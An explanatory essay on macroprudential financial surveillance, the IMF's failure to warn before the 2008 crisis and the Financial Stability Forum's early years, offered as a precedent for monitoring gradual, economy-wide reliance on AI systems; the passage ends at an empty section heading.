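# Financial surveillance before and after 2008 as a precedent for monitoring slow, economy-wide reliance on AI

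## What is macroprudential surveillance, and what would its counterpart for AI watch?

Macroprudential surveillance is the continuous official monitoring of a whole financial system for weaknesses that could seriously harm the wider economy. It grew out of the supervision of individual banks, and economists usually define it by contrast with microprudential oversight, which concerns the safety of each institution. A microprudential examiner looks at one bank's loans, reserves and managers to judge whether it is likely to fail. Macroprudential oversight covers risks to the system as a whole, including those that no single institution creates or sees. Members of the Basel Committee, through which national banking supervisors cooperate, were using the word "macroprudential" by the late 1970s, when they were worried about fast-growing bank lending to developing countries.

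The usual reference for the distinction between microprudential and macroprudential policy is Crockett's *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000), a speech to banking supervisors. Andrew Crockett was then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and meeting place for central banks, and chairman of the Financial Stability Forum (FSF), which had brought financial authorities together since 1999. He said that microprudential policy tries to limit the chance that any one institution fails, mainly to protect its depositors, while macroprudential policy tries to limit the costs of financial distress to the economy. He compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities, with each institution as one holding. A macroprudential overseer is concerned with how the whole portfolio performs, while a microprudential one gives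 every holding equal and separate attention.

The macroprudential overseer can let a small bank fail, wants stricter standards for a large one, and worries most about banks that would get into trouble together. Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, contrasted this approach with the microprudential one in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation* (2003). The microprudential view treats risk as exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside, and sets each bank's safeguards by that bank's own risks. The macroprudential view treats risk as partly endogenous, because banks produce some of it through their collective behavior. The overseer therefore starts with the loss that the system can bear and works down to each institution's contribution.

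Crockett disputed the belief that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". He thought that trying to keep every bank sound was too ambitious, since protecting every bank from failure weakens market discipline. He also thought it could fail to ensure stability, because the way banks pursue soundness matters.

### When every bank sells

*Financial Crises* (Sims, 2019), a set of lecture slides, starts with a bank that has $100 of assets, funded by $94 of borrowing and $6 of equity. Equity is the owners' money, and it takes losses first. Suppose many banks are identical to this one, all holding the same mortgage securities, and the supervisor wants equity of at least 6% of assets. The securities then lose $2 of value at each bank. Equity falls to $4 against $98 of assets, or 4.1%, and the supervisor tells every bank to get back to 6%.

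A bank can do this by raising $2 from new investors. It can also sell $31.33 of securities and use the proceeds to repay debt, because $4 is 6% of the $66.67 that remains. A strictly microprudential supervisor has no reason to prefer one route to the other. But the second route works only if the price holds while the bank sells. One bank selling alone will probably not move the price. If they all sell together, suppose the price falls by 2%:

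| Each bank's position | Assets | Debt | Equity | Equity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | $100.00 | $94.00 | $6.00 | 6.0% |
| After the $2 loss | $98.00 | $94.00 | $4.00 | 4.1% |
| One bank sells, price holds | $66.67 | $62.67 | $4.00 | 6.0% |
| All banks sell, price falls 2% | $65.33 | $63.29 | $2.04 | 3.1% |

Each bank has sold about a third of its assets and is further from 6% than when it began. To reach 6%, it must now sell nearly half of what it has left into the same falling market. The 2% fall is an invented figure, but any fall of more than about 1.3% leaves the banks with a lower ratio than they had before selling, and a fall of 4.1% wipes out their equity. The example depends on a shortage of outside buyers. If pension funds or foreign investors were willing to buy the securities at the old price, the microprudential view would be right and all the banks would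 be safe.

Nobody in this example breaks a rule or makes a foolish choice. Crockett gave a similar example from lending. In a recession, it makes sense for a single bank to tighten its lending standards, but when all banks do so, the economy weakens further and more of their existing loans go bad.

People disagree about how far supervisors apply this lesson in their daily work. Borio joked in 2003 that "We are all (to some extent) macroprudentialists now". By 2015 the top bank regulator in the United States was making the same remark without "to some extent". Kress and Zhang (2024) call the macroprudential label a myth and argue that the rules behind it are still mostly microprudential.

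### Buildup over time and exposure at one moment

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops doing its job and seriously harms the wider economy. In a later conference paper, Borio divided it into two dimensions. The time dimension is how total risk in the system changes over the years, and the cross-sectional dimension is how that risk is distributed across institutions at a given moment.

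Along the time dimension, Borio found much the same sequence behind crises in Latin America, the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia. Business is good and credit is easy to get. Lending pushes up the prices of property and shares, which then serve as security for more lending. Debt accumulates, but it looks modest beside the rising value of the assets bought with it. Then some event reverses the process. The weakness that accumulates is called a vulnerability, and the event that exposes it is called a trigger. Borio considered the trigger "the least interesting aspect of the story", and an unpredictable one. If he was right, overseers would do better to spend the good years watching for vulnerabilities than guessing at triggers.

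The cross-sectional dimension concerns the risk that banks fail together. One bank's failure can spread to others because it cannot pay what it owes them. The 1974 collapse of Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized German bank, raised fears of this contagion. Banks can also share a common exposure, meaning that they depend on the same asset, supplier, model or assumption, as the banks in the example depended on the same securities. Borio argued that common exposures had caused most of the major crises and by far the larger losses, although economists understood contagion better. He cited little direct statistical support, only a study of Austrian banks, and based his case mainly on history.

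The two dimensions need different remedies and different data. For the buildup, Crockett wanted institutions to strengthen their defences in good years so that they could draw on them in bad ones. To monitor it, an overseer needs long runs of totals, such as credit relative to national income. For common exposure, the overseer needs to know who holds what, which totals don't show.

### Why calm can hide vulnerability

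*Towards an operational framework for financial stability*, by the BIS economists Borio and Drehmann (2009), separates financial distress, which is an event, from financial instability, which is a condition. Distress occurs when losses at financial institutions seriously disrupt the economy, or threaten to. A system is unstable when a shock of ordinary size would be enough to cause distress. It can stay unstable for years without any distress occurring. Surveillance is harder during those years because of the "paradox of instability", in which "the financial system can appear strongest precisely when it is most fragile".

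In a boom, borrowers repay on time, so banks set aside little for bad loans and report high profits. Rising asset prices increase banks' equity, and lenders charge risky borrowers only slightly more than safe ones. Calm markets also lower the risk estimates from banks' own models, which allows the banks to take on more risk. All these measures improve as debt builds up, and Crockett observed in 2000 that indicators of risk tend to be lowest near the peak. Borio and Drehmann compare most of the available measures to thermometers, which register a fever once the patient has it, but an overseer needs measures that give earlier warning.

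The paradox can be misused. A sound system also looks calm, so anyone who treats every quiet year as proof of danger can never be proved wrong. Borio and Drehmann instead look for unusually cheap credit combined with unusually fast growth in lending and asset prices. They concede that even in hindsight it is hard to tell whether a quiet period was fragile, because that depends on what a shock would have done. There are also few actual crises to learn from. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites a standard database's figure that a typical developed country spends one year in 43 in a systemic crisis.

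In their account, the shock that really started the boom may have come long before and been good news, such as a financial reform or a perceived improvement in productivity.

### The crisis of 2007 to 2009

House prices in the United States peaked in 2006. American lenders had been granting "subprime" mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit records, and banks had packaged them into complicated securities, selling some slices and keeping others. By mid-2007 defaults were climbing, some hedge funds and mortgage companies had failed, and banks had become wary of lending to each other. Between March and September 2008 the US government supported the rescue of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giants of American mortgage finance. Then another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, collapsed. Capital stopped flowing around the world, and the crisis reached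 emerging economies. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, gives this chronology and notes that analysts still disagreed about how much to blame lax regulation and how much to blame easy money.

Selling like that in the worked example really happened. *Rethinking Capital Regulation* (Kashyap, Rajan and Stein, 2008) describes banks that had paid for mortgage securities with short-term loans. When the housing market turned, they could no longer renew the loans and had to sell the securities. This drove prices down, perhaps below what the securities were worth. Danielsson and Uthemann add that nobody at the time had an overview of the whole market for these products. The Volcker Alliance's *Unfinished Business* cites the US Treasury's estimate that Americans alone lost nearly nine million jobs, more than five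 million homes and almost $13 trillion of household wealth.

### Who had the job of watching

Several bodies had a duty to look out for trouble of this sort. The broadest mandate belonged to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and the economies of its member countries, warns them of risks and advises them on policy. These were the main instruments before 2008:

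| Instrument or body | Who ran it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Article IV consultation | IMF | Regular review of one member country's economy and policies, with a staff visit, a report and a discussion at the IMF's Executive Board |
| *World Economic Outlook* | IMF | Twice-yearly publication on the prospects of the world economy |
| *Global Financial Stability Report* | IMF | Twice-yearly publication on financial markets and the risks in them |
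| Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) | IMF and World Bank, from 1999 | In-depth review of one country's financial system |
| Vulnerability Exercise | IMF, from 2001 | Internal assessment of which emerging economies were most at risk of a crisis |
| Financial Stability Forum | Mainly authorities of advanced economies | Discussion of weak points in the global system, gaps in supervision and good regulatory practice |
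| BIS and the committees it hosts | Central banks | Research, and statistics on debts and risk exposures in the major economies |
| Financial stability reports | Individual central banks | Published reviews of risks to the home country's financial system |

Some of the limits were deliberate. The Vulnerability Exercise left out the advanced economies, where the crisis began. An FSAP needed the agreement of the country concerned, which the United States did not give between 2004 and 2007. The FSF was a place for coordination. Schinasi and Truman (2010), in *Reform of the Global Financial Architecture*, point out that its chair and secretariat spoke for the members, whereas IMF staff could publish their own views. Neither the IMF nor the FSF had the means to prevent a crisis among private banks, and Schinasi and Truman do not hold them fully responsible for failing to do so, but they do fault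 them for not giving candid assessments and not pressing their members harder.

The IMF had drawn up a list of Financial Soundness Indicators, such as banks' capital and bad loans, for use in FSAPs. *Making macroprudential concerns operational*, a BIS speech given in 2004, three years before the crisis, criticized these numbers and the BIS's own as "micro data grossed up to macroprudential dimensions". Adding up the figures for every bank does not show how the banks would affect one another.

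### Reliance on AI as the thing to watch

Reliance on AI means the extent to which tasks and decisions would stop or get worse if AI systems went away, broke down or gave wrong answers. It is different from the number of people or firms that use AI. A hundred thousand office workers using a chatbot to tidy their emails would add many users but little reliance, because they could go back to writing unaided tomorrow. A hospital that sends every scan through one program, and has since let its radiologists go, would add only one organisation to the count but would rely on that program almost completely.

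Officials might be able to track the slow build-up of reliance on AI across an economy as they try to track credit. The comparison holds to some extent both over time and across organisations. Over time, reliance deepens as staff lose practice and firms stop hiring for a task and discard the old manual procedure. Each step may be sensible for the firm that takes it. While the systems work, costs fall and output holds up, so ordinary business figures may look best just as a firm loses the ability to work without AI. At any one moment, many organisations may depend on the same model or supplier and so go wrong together.

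In finance, Danielsson and Uthemann expect a few large vendors to dominate, because computing power, skilled people and data are scarce and give large firms an advantage. They expect institutions that buy from the same vendors to behave alike. They also doubt that financial authorities can keep AI in a purely advisory role. In their view, officials will come to trust the advice and lose other sources of it, until they have no alternative to accepting it and, in effect, "AI becomes the decision-maker whether we want it or not." Danielsson and Uthemann infer this from incentives and do not measure how far any authority has moved in that direction.

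In other respects, credit is a poor guide to monitoring reliance on AI. Credit is measured in money, and every loan appears in the books of both lender and borrower, so statisticians can add it up. Reliance has no unit, and nobody records it. A firm's accounts may show what it pays for AI software, but not what would happen to the firm without it.

The other difference is that reliance on AI may never unwind. On the view that Borio and Drehmann favour, a credit boom must eventually do so, even though nobody can say when, but no one has shown that the same is true of reliance on AI. It could keep deepening, and people could gradually lose influence over decisions without a crash to mark when the loss became serious. Finance researchers judge an early-warning indicator, a statistic that tends to rise before crises, by whether a crisis followed. Without a crisis, researchers would have nothing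 to check an indicator of AI reliance against.

### Seen, measured, acted on

Surveillance can fail at three stages, and it is easy to blame the wrong one. A risk counts here as seen if somebody with a duty to watch identified the vulnerability while it was growing, even if they did not predict the date or the trigger. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office used the same standard when it found that the Fund had given few clear warnings. A risk counts as measured if a figure available at the time could be used to distinguish dangerous growth from ordinary growth. Figures that researchers reconstruct afterwards, knowing how things turned out, are weaker evidence. A risk counts as acted on if somebody with the power to change rules, lending or behaviour did so because of the warning. Schinasi and Truman cite the economist Stanley Fischer's point that warnings are worth little unless they lead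 to action.

A supervisor may see a danger, and even have a figure for it, but lack the legal power or the nerve to act, so a crisis can arrive even when surveillance has detected the danger. Danielsson and Uthemann think it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, since an authority that saw one coming would have taken precautions and prevented it. That would make surveillance look futile, but their reasoning assumes that authorities act on what they see. They are right that successes leave little trace, which tilts any tally of past surveillance towards its failures.

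## Why did the IMF not warn of the 2008 crisis?

The fullest inquiry into the IMF's performance came from its own Independent Evaluation Office, which works at arm's length from the Fund's managers and its Executive Board of 24 directors, who represent the member countries. The office's evaluation, published in 2011, covers the period from 2004 to the start of the crisis in mid-2007, and parts of 2008. The evaluators read public and internal documents on 40 economies, interviewed IMF staff, Board members, national officials and people at other institutions, and held focus groups and workshops. They also used surveys from the office's other evaluations and an October 2009 questionnaire in which one of the IMF's area departments, each of which covers a region, asked its own staff what went wrong.

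The evaluators used triangulation, accepting a finding when independent sources agreed on it. They examined outlying views more closely and dropped any for which they found no other support. This gives some weight to the evaluation's many anonymous quotations. It is also slightly awkward, because the evaluation was investigating why the IMF had ignored people with outlying views.

The evaluators asked whether the IMF had spotted the weaknesses and told its members, not whether it had predicted the crisis. They admitted using hindsight and defended this by saying that they wanted to draw lessons, not hold individuals to account. Hindsight helped them most in picking out the relevant risks from the long lists the IMF had published, which would have been harder for anyone reading those lists in 2005.

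### The right risks under cheerful headlines

In the April 2004 *World Economic Outlook*, IMF staff described the world's prospects as "among the rosiest" in a decade. In April 2007, nine months after American house prices peaked, they forecast continued strong growth and judged that global risks had declined since September 2006.

The *Global Financial Stability Report* had described much of what later went wrong. Banks were using new securities to pass on credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay, to other investors. In spring 2004 the report asked where the risk had gone and whether its new holders could manage it. In 2005 it warned that financial firms used such similar risk models that they might all rush to sell at once. The *World Economic Outlook* estimated in autumn 2004 that house prices were 10 to 20 percent higher than economic conditions could explain in Australia,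 Britain, Ireland and Spain, and about 10 percent higher in the United States. In spring 2006 it reported that unconventional, riskier loans had made up about 40 percent of American mortgage lending in 2005.

These warnings were general and did not estimate how large the losses might be. Each issue of the two publications listed five or six risks, and the two lists had little in common. Some national officials later complained to the evaluators of a "laundry list" with no sense of probability or urgency, and many admitted they had read only the executive summaries.

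The one risk that everybody remembered was "global imbalances". The United States was buying far more from abroad than it sold and borrowing the difference. The IMF feared that foreign lenders would lose confidence and that the dollar would fall suddenly, causing a recession. When the crisis came, investors instead fled to the dollar. The money flowing into the United States mattered because it helped push up asset prices and feed demand for riskier securities, but IMF staff did not make that connection.

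Angana Banerji's background paper for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office describes how staff wrote, in a draft of the spring 2006 *Global Financial Stability Report*, that the spreading of credit risk had made banks and the whole financial system more resilient. They had little evidence for this. They acknowledged that they lacked data on who was exposed to what, and that surveys showed eight to ten dealers holding about 70 percent of the gross positions in the instruments used to spread the risk. Ten of the 24 directors, with 37 percent of the votes, thought the conclusion too optimistic, and five more accepted it only with reservations. One director argued that less risk might have left the banks than people imagined, because to protect its reputation a bank might have to absorb losses on securities it had sold. Many IMF departments also wanted a more balanced text, and the Fund's top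 managers suggested calling the analysis tentative. The IMF published the conclusion with its caveats, and it became accepted wisdom there that the new instruments made the system safer.

### Rajan's speech and the 2006 paper

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, spoke at the Federal Reserve's annual conference at Jackson Hole. The prevailing view was that financial innovation had made economies safer by spreading risk. Rajan agreed that it could spread risk, but thought that under some conditions it could also leave countries more exposed to financial turmoil. Low interest rates added to investment managers' growing incentives to take risks, which could drive asset prices away from what the assets were worth. Savings were moving into the hands of firms that were not banks, and trade in credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default, was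 growing exponentially. If confidence was lost, banks might stop lending to one another. Rajan wanted closer supervision of the large institutions at the center of the system and said people should prepare for an unlikely but very costly downturn.

The audience for Rajan's speech was hostile. The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument in articles, but it did not change the Fund's work program or its later flagship publications. The reason insiders most often gave the evaluators was that colleagues thought the danger improbable because they believed financial markets were inherently stable. Others said that some of the Fund's financial experts disagreed with the analysis, that matters such as managers' pay fell outside the IMF's remit, or that colleagues objected to the chief economist taking the lead on finance. The evaluators did not choose between these accounts,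 but concluded that nobody had clear responsibility for following up. In an annex, they also say that Rajan spoke in a personal capacity, which would have made it easier to treat the speech as one economist's opinion.

The second internal warning is ambiguous. In June 2006 a team of the IMF's financial experts wrote a background paper for talks on global imbalances between China, the euro area, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The team had to judge whether American and European banks could survive a disorderly fall in the dollar. For the American part, they used combined data on 20 large banking groups, looked at losses on three kinds of loan that made up about 70 percent of the groups' lending, and concluded that the banks would cope.

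They also wrote that their information was "crude and partial" and described the gaps. Banks in several countries held securities backed by American mortgages, many of which were new types with little default history. Nobody knew where the transferred risks had ended up, so hidden concentrations could spread trouble from one institution to another. The team asked for talks with regulators to get better data.

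The briefing paper for the talks kept the gist of the analysis and emphasized its comforting conclusion. One staff member told Banerji that the background paper then "disappeared into hyperspace". Senior staff said that the US team had supplied a more benign assessment, and that financial stability was a matter for the *Global Financial Stability Report*, not the talks. That report did not take up the analysis either. Two financial departments were about to merge, and key people left after the merger.

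IMF staff became more alarmed once the crisis had begun. They estimated the likely losses at $170 billion to $200 billion in autumn 2007 and at about $1 trillion the following April, a figure that some senior officials in advanced countries called alarmist. On March 17, 2008, just after the rescue of Bear Stearns, staff concluded in an unpublished analysis that Lehman Brothers would be the bank worst affected by Bear Stearns's troubles. They put the chance of the entire system defaulting at more than 20 percent under certain conditions. The Fund had also proposed that the main countries discuss using public money to calm the markets, but those countries politely declined. By July, two months before Lehman failed, staff were telling the Board that the risk of an extreme financial event had eased.

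### What the IMF did not examine

The United States turned down repeated requests for a Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) review while problems were building in its mortgage market. According to *After the Supernova*, more than 120 countries had taken part before the United States did, and the IMF's team held over 150 meetings for the US review between October 2009 and March 2010. The evaluators regretted that no review took place earlier, because experts with a mandate to look at the whole system might have followed up the risks listed in the *Global Financial Stability Report*.

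An earlier American FSAP might not have led to a warning, though. Britain had a follow-up review in February 2006, and IMF staff noted the banks' growing dependence on "wholesale" funding (money borrowed from other financial firms and investors rather than depositors) and the spread of subprime lending. They nevertheless called the British banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies. Two years later the British government nationalized Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The IMF's own review of the program in 2009 found that staff tended to open reports on rich countries with good news, perhaps to avoid conflict with national officials, and to test banks against shocks that were too mild. Most of the reports also ignored what was happening in other countries.

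The second omission was the IMF's own choice to leave rich countries out of the Vulnerability Exercise. For emerging economies, the exercise seems to have worked. Using data from September 2007, staff rated every country that later asked for an IMF program as having medium or high vulnerability. This does not show how many of the countries they rated as vulnerable turned out to be fine, but the ratings did focus attention and led to firmer warnings to the countries concerned.

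As early as 2003 or 2004, some senior staff and Board members suggested including the rich countries in the IMF's vulnerability exercise. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office could not fully establish why this was not done, but some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments about it. In 2009, IMF staff applied a new version of the exercise to figures available in 2006, and it identified the United States, Britain and Iceland as vulnerable. However, staff had designed the new version knowing what had happened in the crisis.

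A similar assumption influenced the research. In April 2004 staff studied credit booms only in emerging markets because they considered such booms rarer and less costly in industrial countries. Two years later they took much the same approach to household debt, although they reported that it was as large in advanced countries.

### Iceland and Switzerland

Between 2003 and 2007 Iceland's banks grew from about 100 percent of the country's annual income to almost 1,000 percent. At that size a government cannot realistically rescue its banks from its own resources. IMF staff noted the figure in their 2007 review but did not present it as an urgent weakness. They worried more about the economy overheating, called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" and thought the banks were well placed to withstand shocks. One member of the Executive Board objected that Iceland was in effect a hedge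 fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. Investment banks were also raising doubts, but none of this affected the Fund's surveillance. After the review, the IMF had nobody in charge of its Iceland work for about six months.

In February 2007, an IMF task force reported on how staff could bring finance into their country reviews, and it cited the analysis of Iceland as a good example of how to connect banks, markets and the wider economy. In August 2008, weeks before Iceland's banks collapsed, the IMF issued two documents on the country. In an update of the FSAP, staff cited stress tests suggesting that the banking system was resilient. In the annual review, they warned of possible severe financial strain.

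The IMF did better in Switzerland. Finance is so important there that IMF staff had long paid attention to it, and the Swiss authorities welcomed their criticism. In an FSAP update in May 2007, staff raised concerns about how much the two largest banks had borrowed and how exposed they were abroad. They also considered what a collapse in American house prices might do, a scenario close to what happened. But the IMF staff who wrote that year's general review of Switzerland played the concerns down.

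### The four groups of causes

The evaluators sorted the causes into analytical weaknesses, organizational impediments, internal governance problems, and political constraints. They conceded that the groups overlap and that any ranking is subjective.

The evaluators mainly blamed analytical weaknesses, above all "groupthink", the tendency of a close-knit group to argue within shared assumptions that nobody tests. IMF staff were mostly macroeconomists, who study national economies as a whole. They generally believed that market discipline would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble and that big crises did not happen in advanced economies. They also deferred to the Federal Reserve and its counterparts, which had more data and large research staffs. The evaluators called this deference "intellectual capture".

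The evaluators suggest that staff also favored evidence for the risk they already feared. In 2006 IMF economists found that the American external deficit had closely followed the gap between what households saved and what they invested, and had little to do with the federal budget. The Fund kept recommending budget cuts to reduce the external deficit and gave little attention to household borrowing.

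The mathematical models that the IMF used most in policy discussions also included only a rudimentary treatment of money and asset markets. When staff did examine the balance sheets of households and banks, they valued assets at current market prices. Inflated house prices therefore made borrowers look richer and safer, the paradox that Borio and Drehmann described.

The second group of causes concerns how the IMF divided its work. Staff spoke of "silos", units that did not share information or ask each other for advice. The research department urged that the *Global Financial Stability Report* examine what falling house prices would do to American banks, but did not raise the same alarm in its own *World Economic Outlook*. One area department stressed the risks described in a draft of the *Global Financial Stability Report*, then failed to examine them in the major countries it was responsible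 for. Comments from other departments usually arrived when a document was nearly finished, too late to correct anything but fatal errors. Financial specialists, whom many macroeconomists did not take seriously, needed an area department's permission to assess an important country. One senior official said it could take five days to negotiate who would sign a memo.

Under internal governance the evaluators put incentives and oversight. Several senior staff members thought that strong dissent could ruin a career, while nobody suffered for a conventional judgment that turned out wrong. The people at the top also changed often. Managing directors, their deputies and the chief economic and financial advisers had stayed an average of six and a half years in the 1990s. Between 2001 and mid-2008 the average was about two years, and in the period that the evaluators studied the IMF had three managing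 directors and an acting one. As the crisis began, managers were busy cutting the Fund's own staff. The surveys also give some support to the complaints about silos and incentives:

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of one area department, October 2009 | Work on vulnerabilities and crisis risks should be a priority | 98% |
| Same survey | Incentives are a hurdle to work across countries | About 85% |
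| Same survey | Their ideas and opinions get a hearing | Just under half |
| Same survey | Their department makes itself heard when the IMF reviews its major documents | Under a third |
| Same survey | Country teams learn enough from one another | One fifth |
| IMF staff, survey for an evaluation of IMF research | They have little incentive to share information about countries | 64% |
| Area department staff, same evaluation | They seldom or never use the *Global Financial Stability Report* | Almost half |
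| Officials of large emerging economies | IMF surveillance serves its largest shareholders | 86% |

These are opinions, and the area department's staff gave theirs after the crisis, when nearly everyone favored more work on crisis risks. Their answers cannot show what they thought in 2006. The figure for use of the *Global Financial Stability Report* is better evidence because it concerns what people did.

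The evaluators found less political pressure than an outsider might suspect, given that the largest shareholders have the most votes. Staff and managers said that American officials had applied no overt pressure to change the IMF's message. Officials in some other large advanced economies did press hard, and one staff member described the concluding meetings as "really just negotiation sessions on language". Governments rarely asked the IMF to replace members of the visiting team, but staff throughout the Fund knew that it happened. The evaluators thought that self-censorship, which such stories encourage, was the only political factor that might have mattered much.

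Large shareholders also influenced what the IMF worked on. Many people at the IMF believed these shareholders had driven a 2007 decision that directed staff to concentrate on exchange rates. Disputes over how to apply the decision were still delaying several countries' reviews in December 2008. In Latvia, where staff had clearly warned about the banks, an argument over the exchange rate damaged relations with the government just before the crisis.

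### How the IMF replied

The managing director accepted the criticism, calling the failure to warn "a humbling fact", and endorsed most of the recommendations. The staff also agreed with the recommendations but disputed the diagnosis. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and thought the evaluators should have asked how staff weighed contrary opinions against the much larger body of mainstream evidence. They also doubted that hiring a wider range of people would have helped. Most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too, and the economists the evaluators praised for their foresight mostly held doctorates from American or British universities.

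Staff objected most firmly to the evaluators' finding that missing data was a problem but not a core reason for the failure. They replied that they had lacked information on what banks held off their balance sheets and how institutions were connected, and that national supervisors had refused to share what they knew about the biggest banks. Many Board members agreed. The evaluators had already answered part of this objection. The IMF had ignored or misread plenty of data on credit growth and household debt, and it had warned emerging economies on the basis of thinner data. A lack of data did not stop staff from praising American and British finance. Staff also produced the April 2008 estimate of losses without access to any new data, though this is weaker evidence because signs of trouble had been visible in markets for months by then.

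Both sides are probably partly right, because IMF staff could have seen from the available data that household debt and house prices were growing dangerously, but could not have worked out which banks would fail. The IMF therefore had reason to tell its members that it did not know where the risk was. It had instead told them that the risk was safely spread.

The ten outside advisers to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office were harsher than its evaluators, seeing "a case of complete intellectual capture" by the authorities of the United States and other advanced countries. They also went further on politics, noting that major countries had put pressure on the IMF over its global messages and its reviews of other countries. The advisers were not neutral judges. William White was among the few economists known for warning early, and several others had been senior officials who received the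 IMF's visiting teams. These former officials recalled that the teams had rarely discussed how trouble in the advanced economies might reach their countries.

The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of stressing risks. Staff replied that this would produce routine lists of dangers and teach governments to ignore them. The objection is serious, because the IMF was already publishing such lists before 2007 and governments were ignoring them. This also suggests that readers needed a shorter, ranked list of risks with some estimate of the damage.

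### Weighing the causes

Poor organization cannot explain why the IMF's warnings differed between countries. The same silos and turnover at the top affected all the reviews, yet staff repeatedly warned emerging economies with credit booms while praising the United States and Britain and even advising Germany and Canada to make their banks more profitable and innovative. Staff thought differently about rich countries and were less ready to contradict those countries' officials. They also had better tools for emerging economies, whose problems, such as large external deficits, were the kind macroeconomists had learned to recognize in earlier crises.

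The evidence favors the explanation that IMF staff sincerely believed American banks were sound over the explanation that they were afraid to question them. The two are hard to tell apart because either would have led staff to write the same reports. In confidential Board sessions, staff were about as optimistic as in public, and Banerji found no sign that they had told senior policymakers anything different in private. This is not conclusive, since the Board represents the same governments that staff may have feared. Iceland is better evidence, because it was far too small to intimidate the IMF and staff still admired its banks. The evidence for fear of reprisal is mainly testimony that staff gave after the crisis, and people who kept quiet have some reason to blame the incentives.

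The spring 2006 episode shows that the staff had some reason to object to the word "groupthink", which is not quite right. Many people at the IMF doubted the official optimism and put their doubts in writing, but nobody had to answer them. The division of work and weak oversight best explain this part of the failure, including what happened to Rajan's speech and the 2006 paper, where people had seen at least part of the danger but no one had the job of pursuing it. A monitor of reliance on AI could face both problems. It would probably know less about the systems than the companies supplying them, and so might adopt their confidence. It might well also have skeptics on its staff whose memos went unanswered.

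The organizational faults were old. After Mexico's crisis, a 1995 review found that the IMF's culture discouraged frank discussion of risks. Further reviews in 1999, 2001, 2005 and 2006 recommended that the IMF connect its work on finance with its work on economies, and the outside advisers were frustrated to be repeating the advice in 2010. These faults help explain why the few people who were right had so little effect, but they had lasted too long to explain why the IMF failed at this particular moment.

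Most of the national officials interviewed did not blame the IMF's country teams, saying that the long calm had reassured them too. This does little to excuse the IMF, because much of its confidence had come from those officials.

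## What did central banks and the Financial Stability Forum see, and why did they not act?

The national officials whose confidence had reassured the IMF also met twice a year at the Financial Stability Forum (FSF), where senior people from the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of rich countries discussed what might go wrong in the financial system. The FSF published very little about these meetings and would not say who had attended. *How Global Watchdogs Missed a World of Trouble* (Blustein, 2012) reconstructs them from interviews with scores of participants and thousands of pages of confidential notes and minutes. The FSF's secretariat wrote the minutes, so they would not record doubts that members kept private. The interviewees spoke after the crisis, so hindsight may have affected their accounts.

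### A forum for other countries' crises

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, created the FSF in 1999, after financial crises in Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Brazil. The G7 had asked Hans Tietmeyer, the outgoing president of Germany's central bank, for a plan. He observed that many national and international bodies each watched part of the financial system, but none had enough information to judge the risks to the whole. He proposed bringing their top officials together, partly so that they would stop treating microprudential and macroprudential questions separately.

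Stanley Fischer, then the IMF's first deputy managing director, thought this work belonged to the IMF and argued bitterly with Crockett, the FSF's first chairman. Fischer had a point, since the IMF already had a mandate for surveillance and almost every country was a member. But G7 officials thought the IMF knew more about budgets than about banks, and they could not always control its staff or Executive Board. Finance ministries also wanted to hear more about regulation, because they would have to pay if a crisis spread from abroad. Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, wanted a global regulator with large new powers but found little support.

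Each G7 country had three seats on the Forum. Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore had fewer, and Switzerland joined in 2007. Canada's finance minister argued for admitting emerging economies, but other G7 members, above all the United States, refused. The IMF, the World Bank, the BIS and the committees that write international standards for banking, securities and insurance also sent officials. The secretariat never had more than the equivalent of seven and a half full-time staff, most of them on loan. Crockett told Blustein the BIS, which paid the salaries, would have paid for many more people, but the G7 did not want to hand control to another independent bureaucracy like the IMF's. He also said the members had imagined crises would happen only in emerging economies.

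The FSF's early work reflected that assumption. One of its first working groups sorted offshore financial centers, many of them small islands, into three groups by how well they supervised finance. The lowest group had 25 members, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama, and the working group warned that in extreme cases rich countries might ban financial dealings with them. Laurence Meyer, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, asked whether offshore centers were really a threat. The working group conceded that they had not caused systemic trouble. The warning still led to better regulation. The Bahamas hired respected former American and British officials to improve its rules, and by 2005 standards had risen enough for the FSF to withdraw its list.

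The FSF also picked twelve sets of international standards and urged emerging economies to adopt them. The IMF and the World Bank checked compliance, partly through the FSAP, but countries could decline to take part or keep the results secret. Timothy Geithner, then a senior US Treasury official, complained in September 2000 that investors were not paying attention to the standards, so a country lost nothing by ignoring them. Blustein leaves open whether the standards helped emerging economies through the later crisis. Some observers credit them with doing so, but a study of Southeast Asian reforms found much "mock compliance".

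American officials did not want similar scrutiny at home. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, opposed an FSAP review because he thought it pointless to spend time with an IMF team on shortcomings that everybody already knew about. Under President George W. Bush, the Treasury wanted the FSF to be a place for communication, with no power to bind the United States. Randal Quarles, who attended for the Treasury, explained that Congress would object if it thought foreigners had obtained commitments from the American government. European members asked for more international monitoring of hedge funds, credit rating agencies and insurers, but did not get it. After its first three working groups reported, the FSF set up no others until the crisis.

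### What the members noticed

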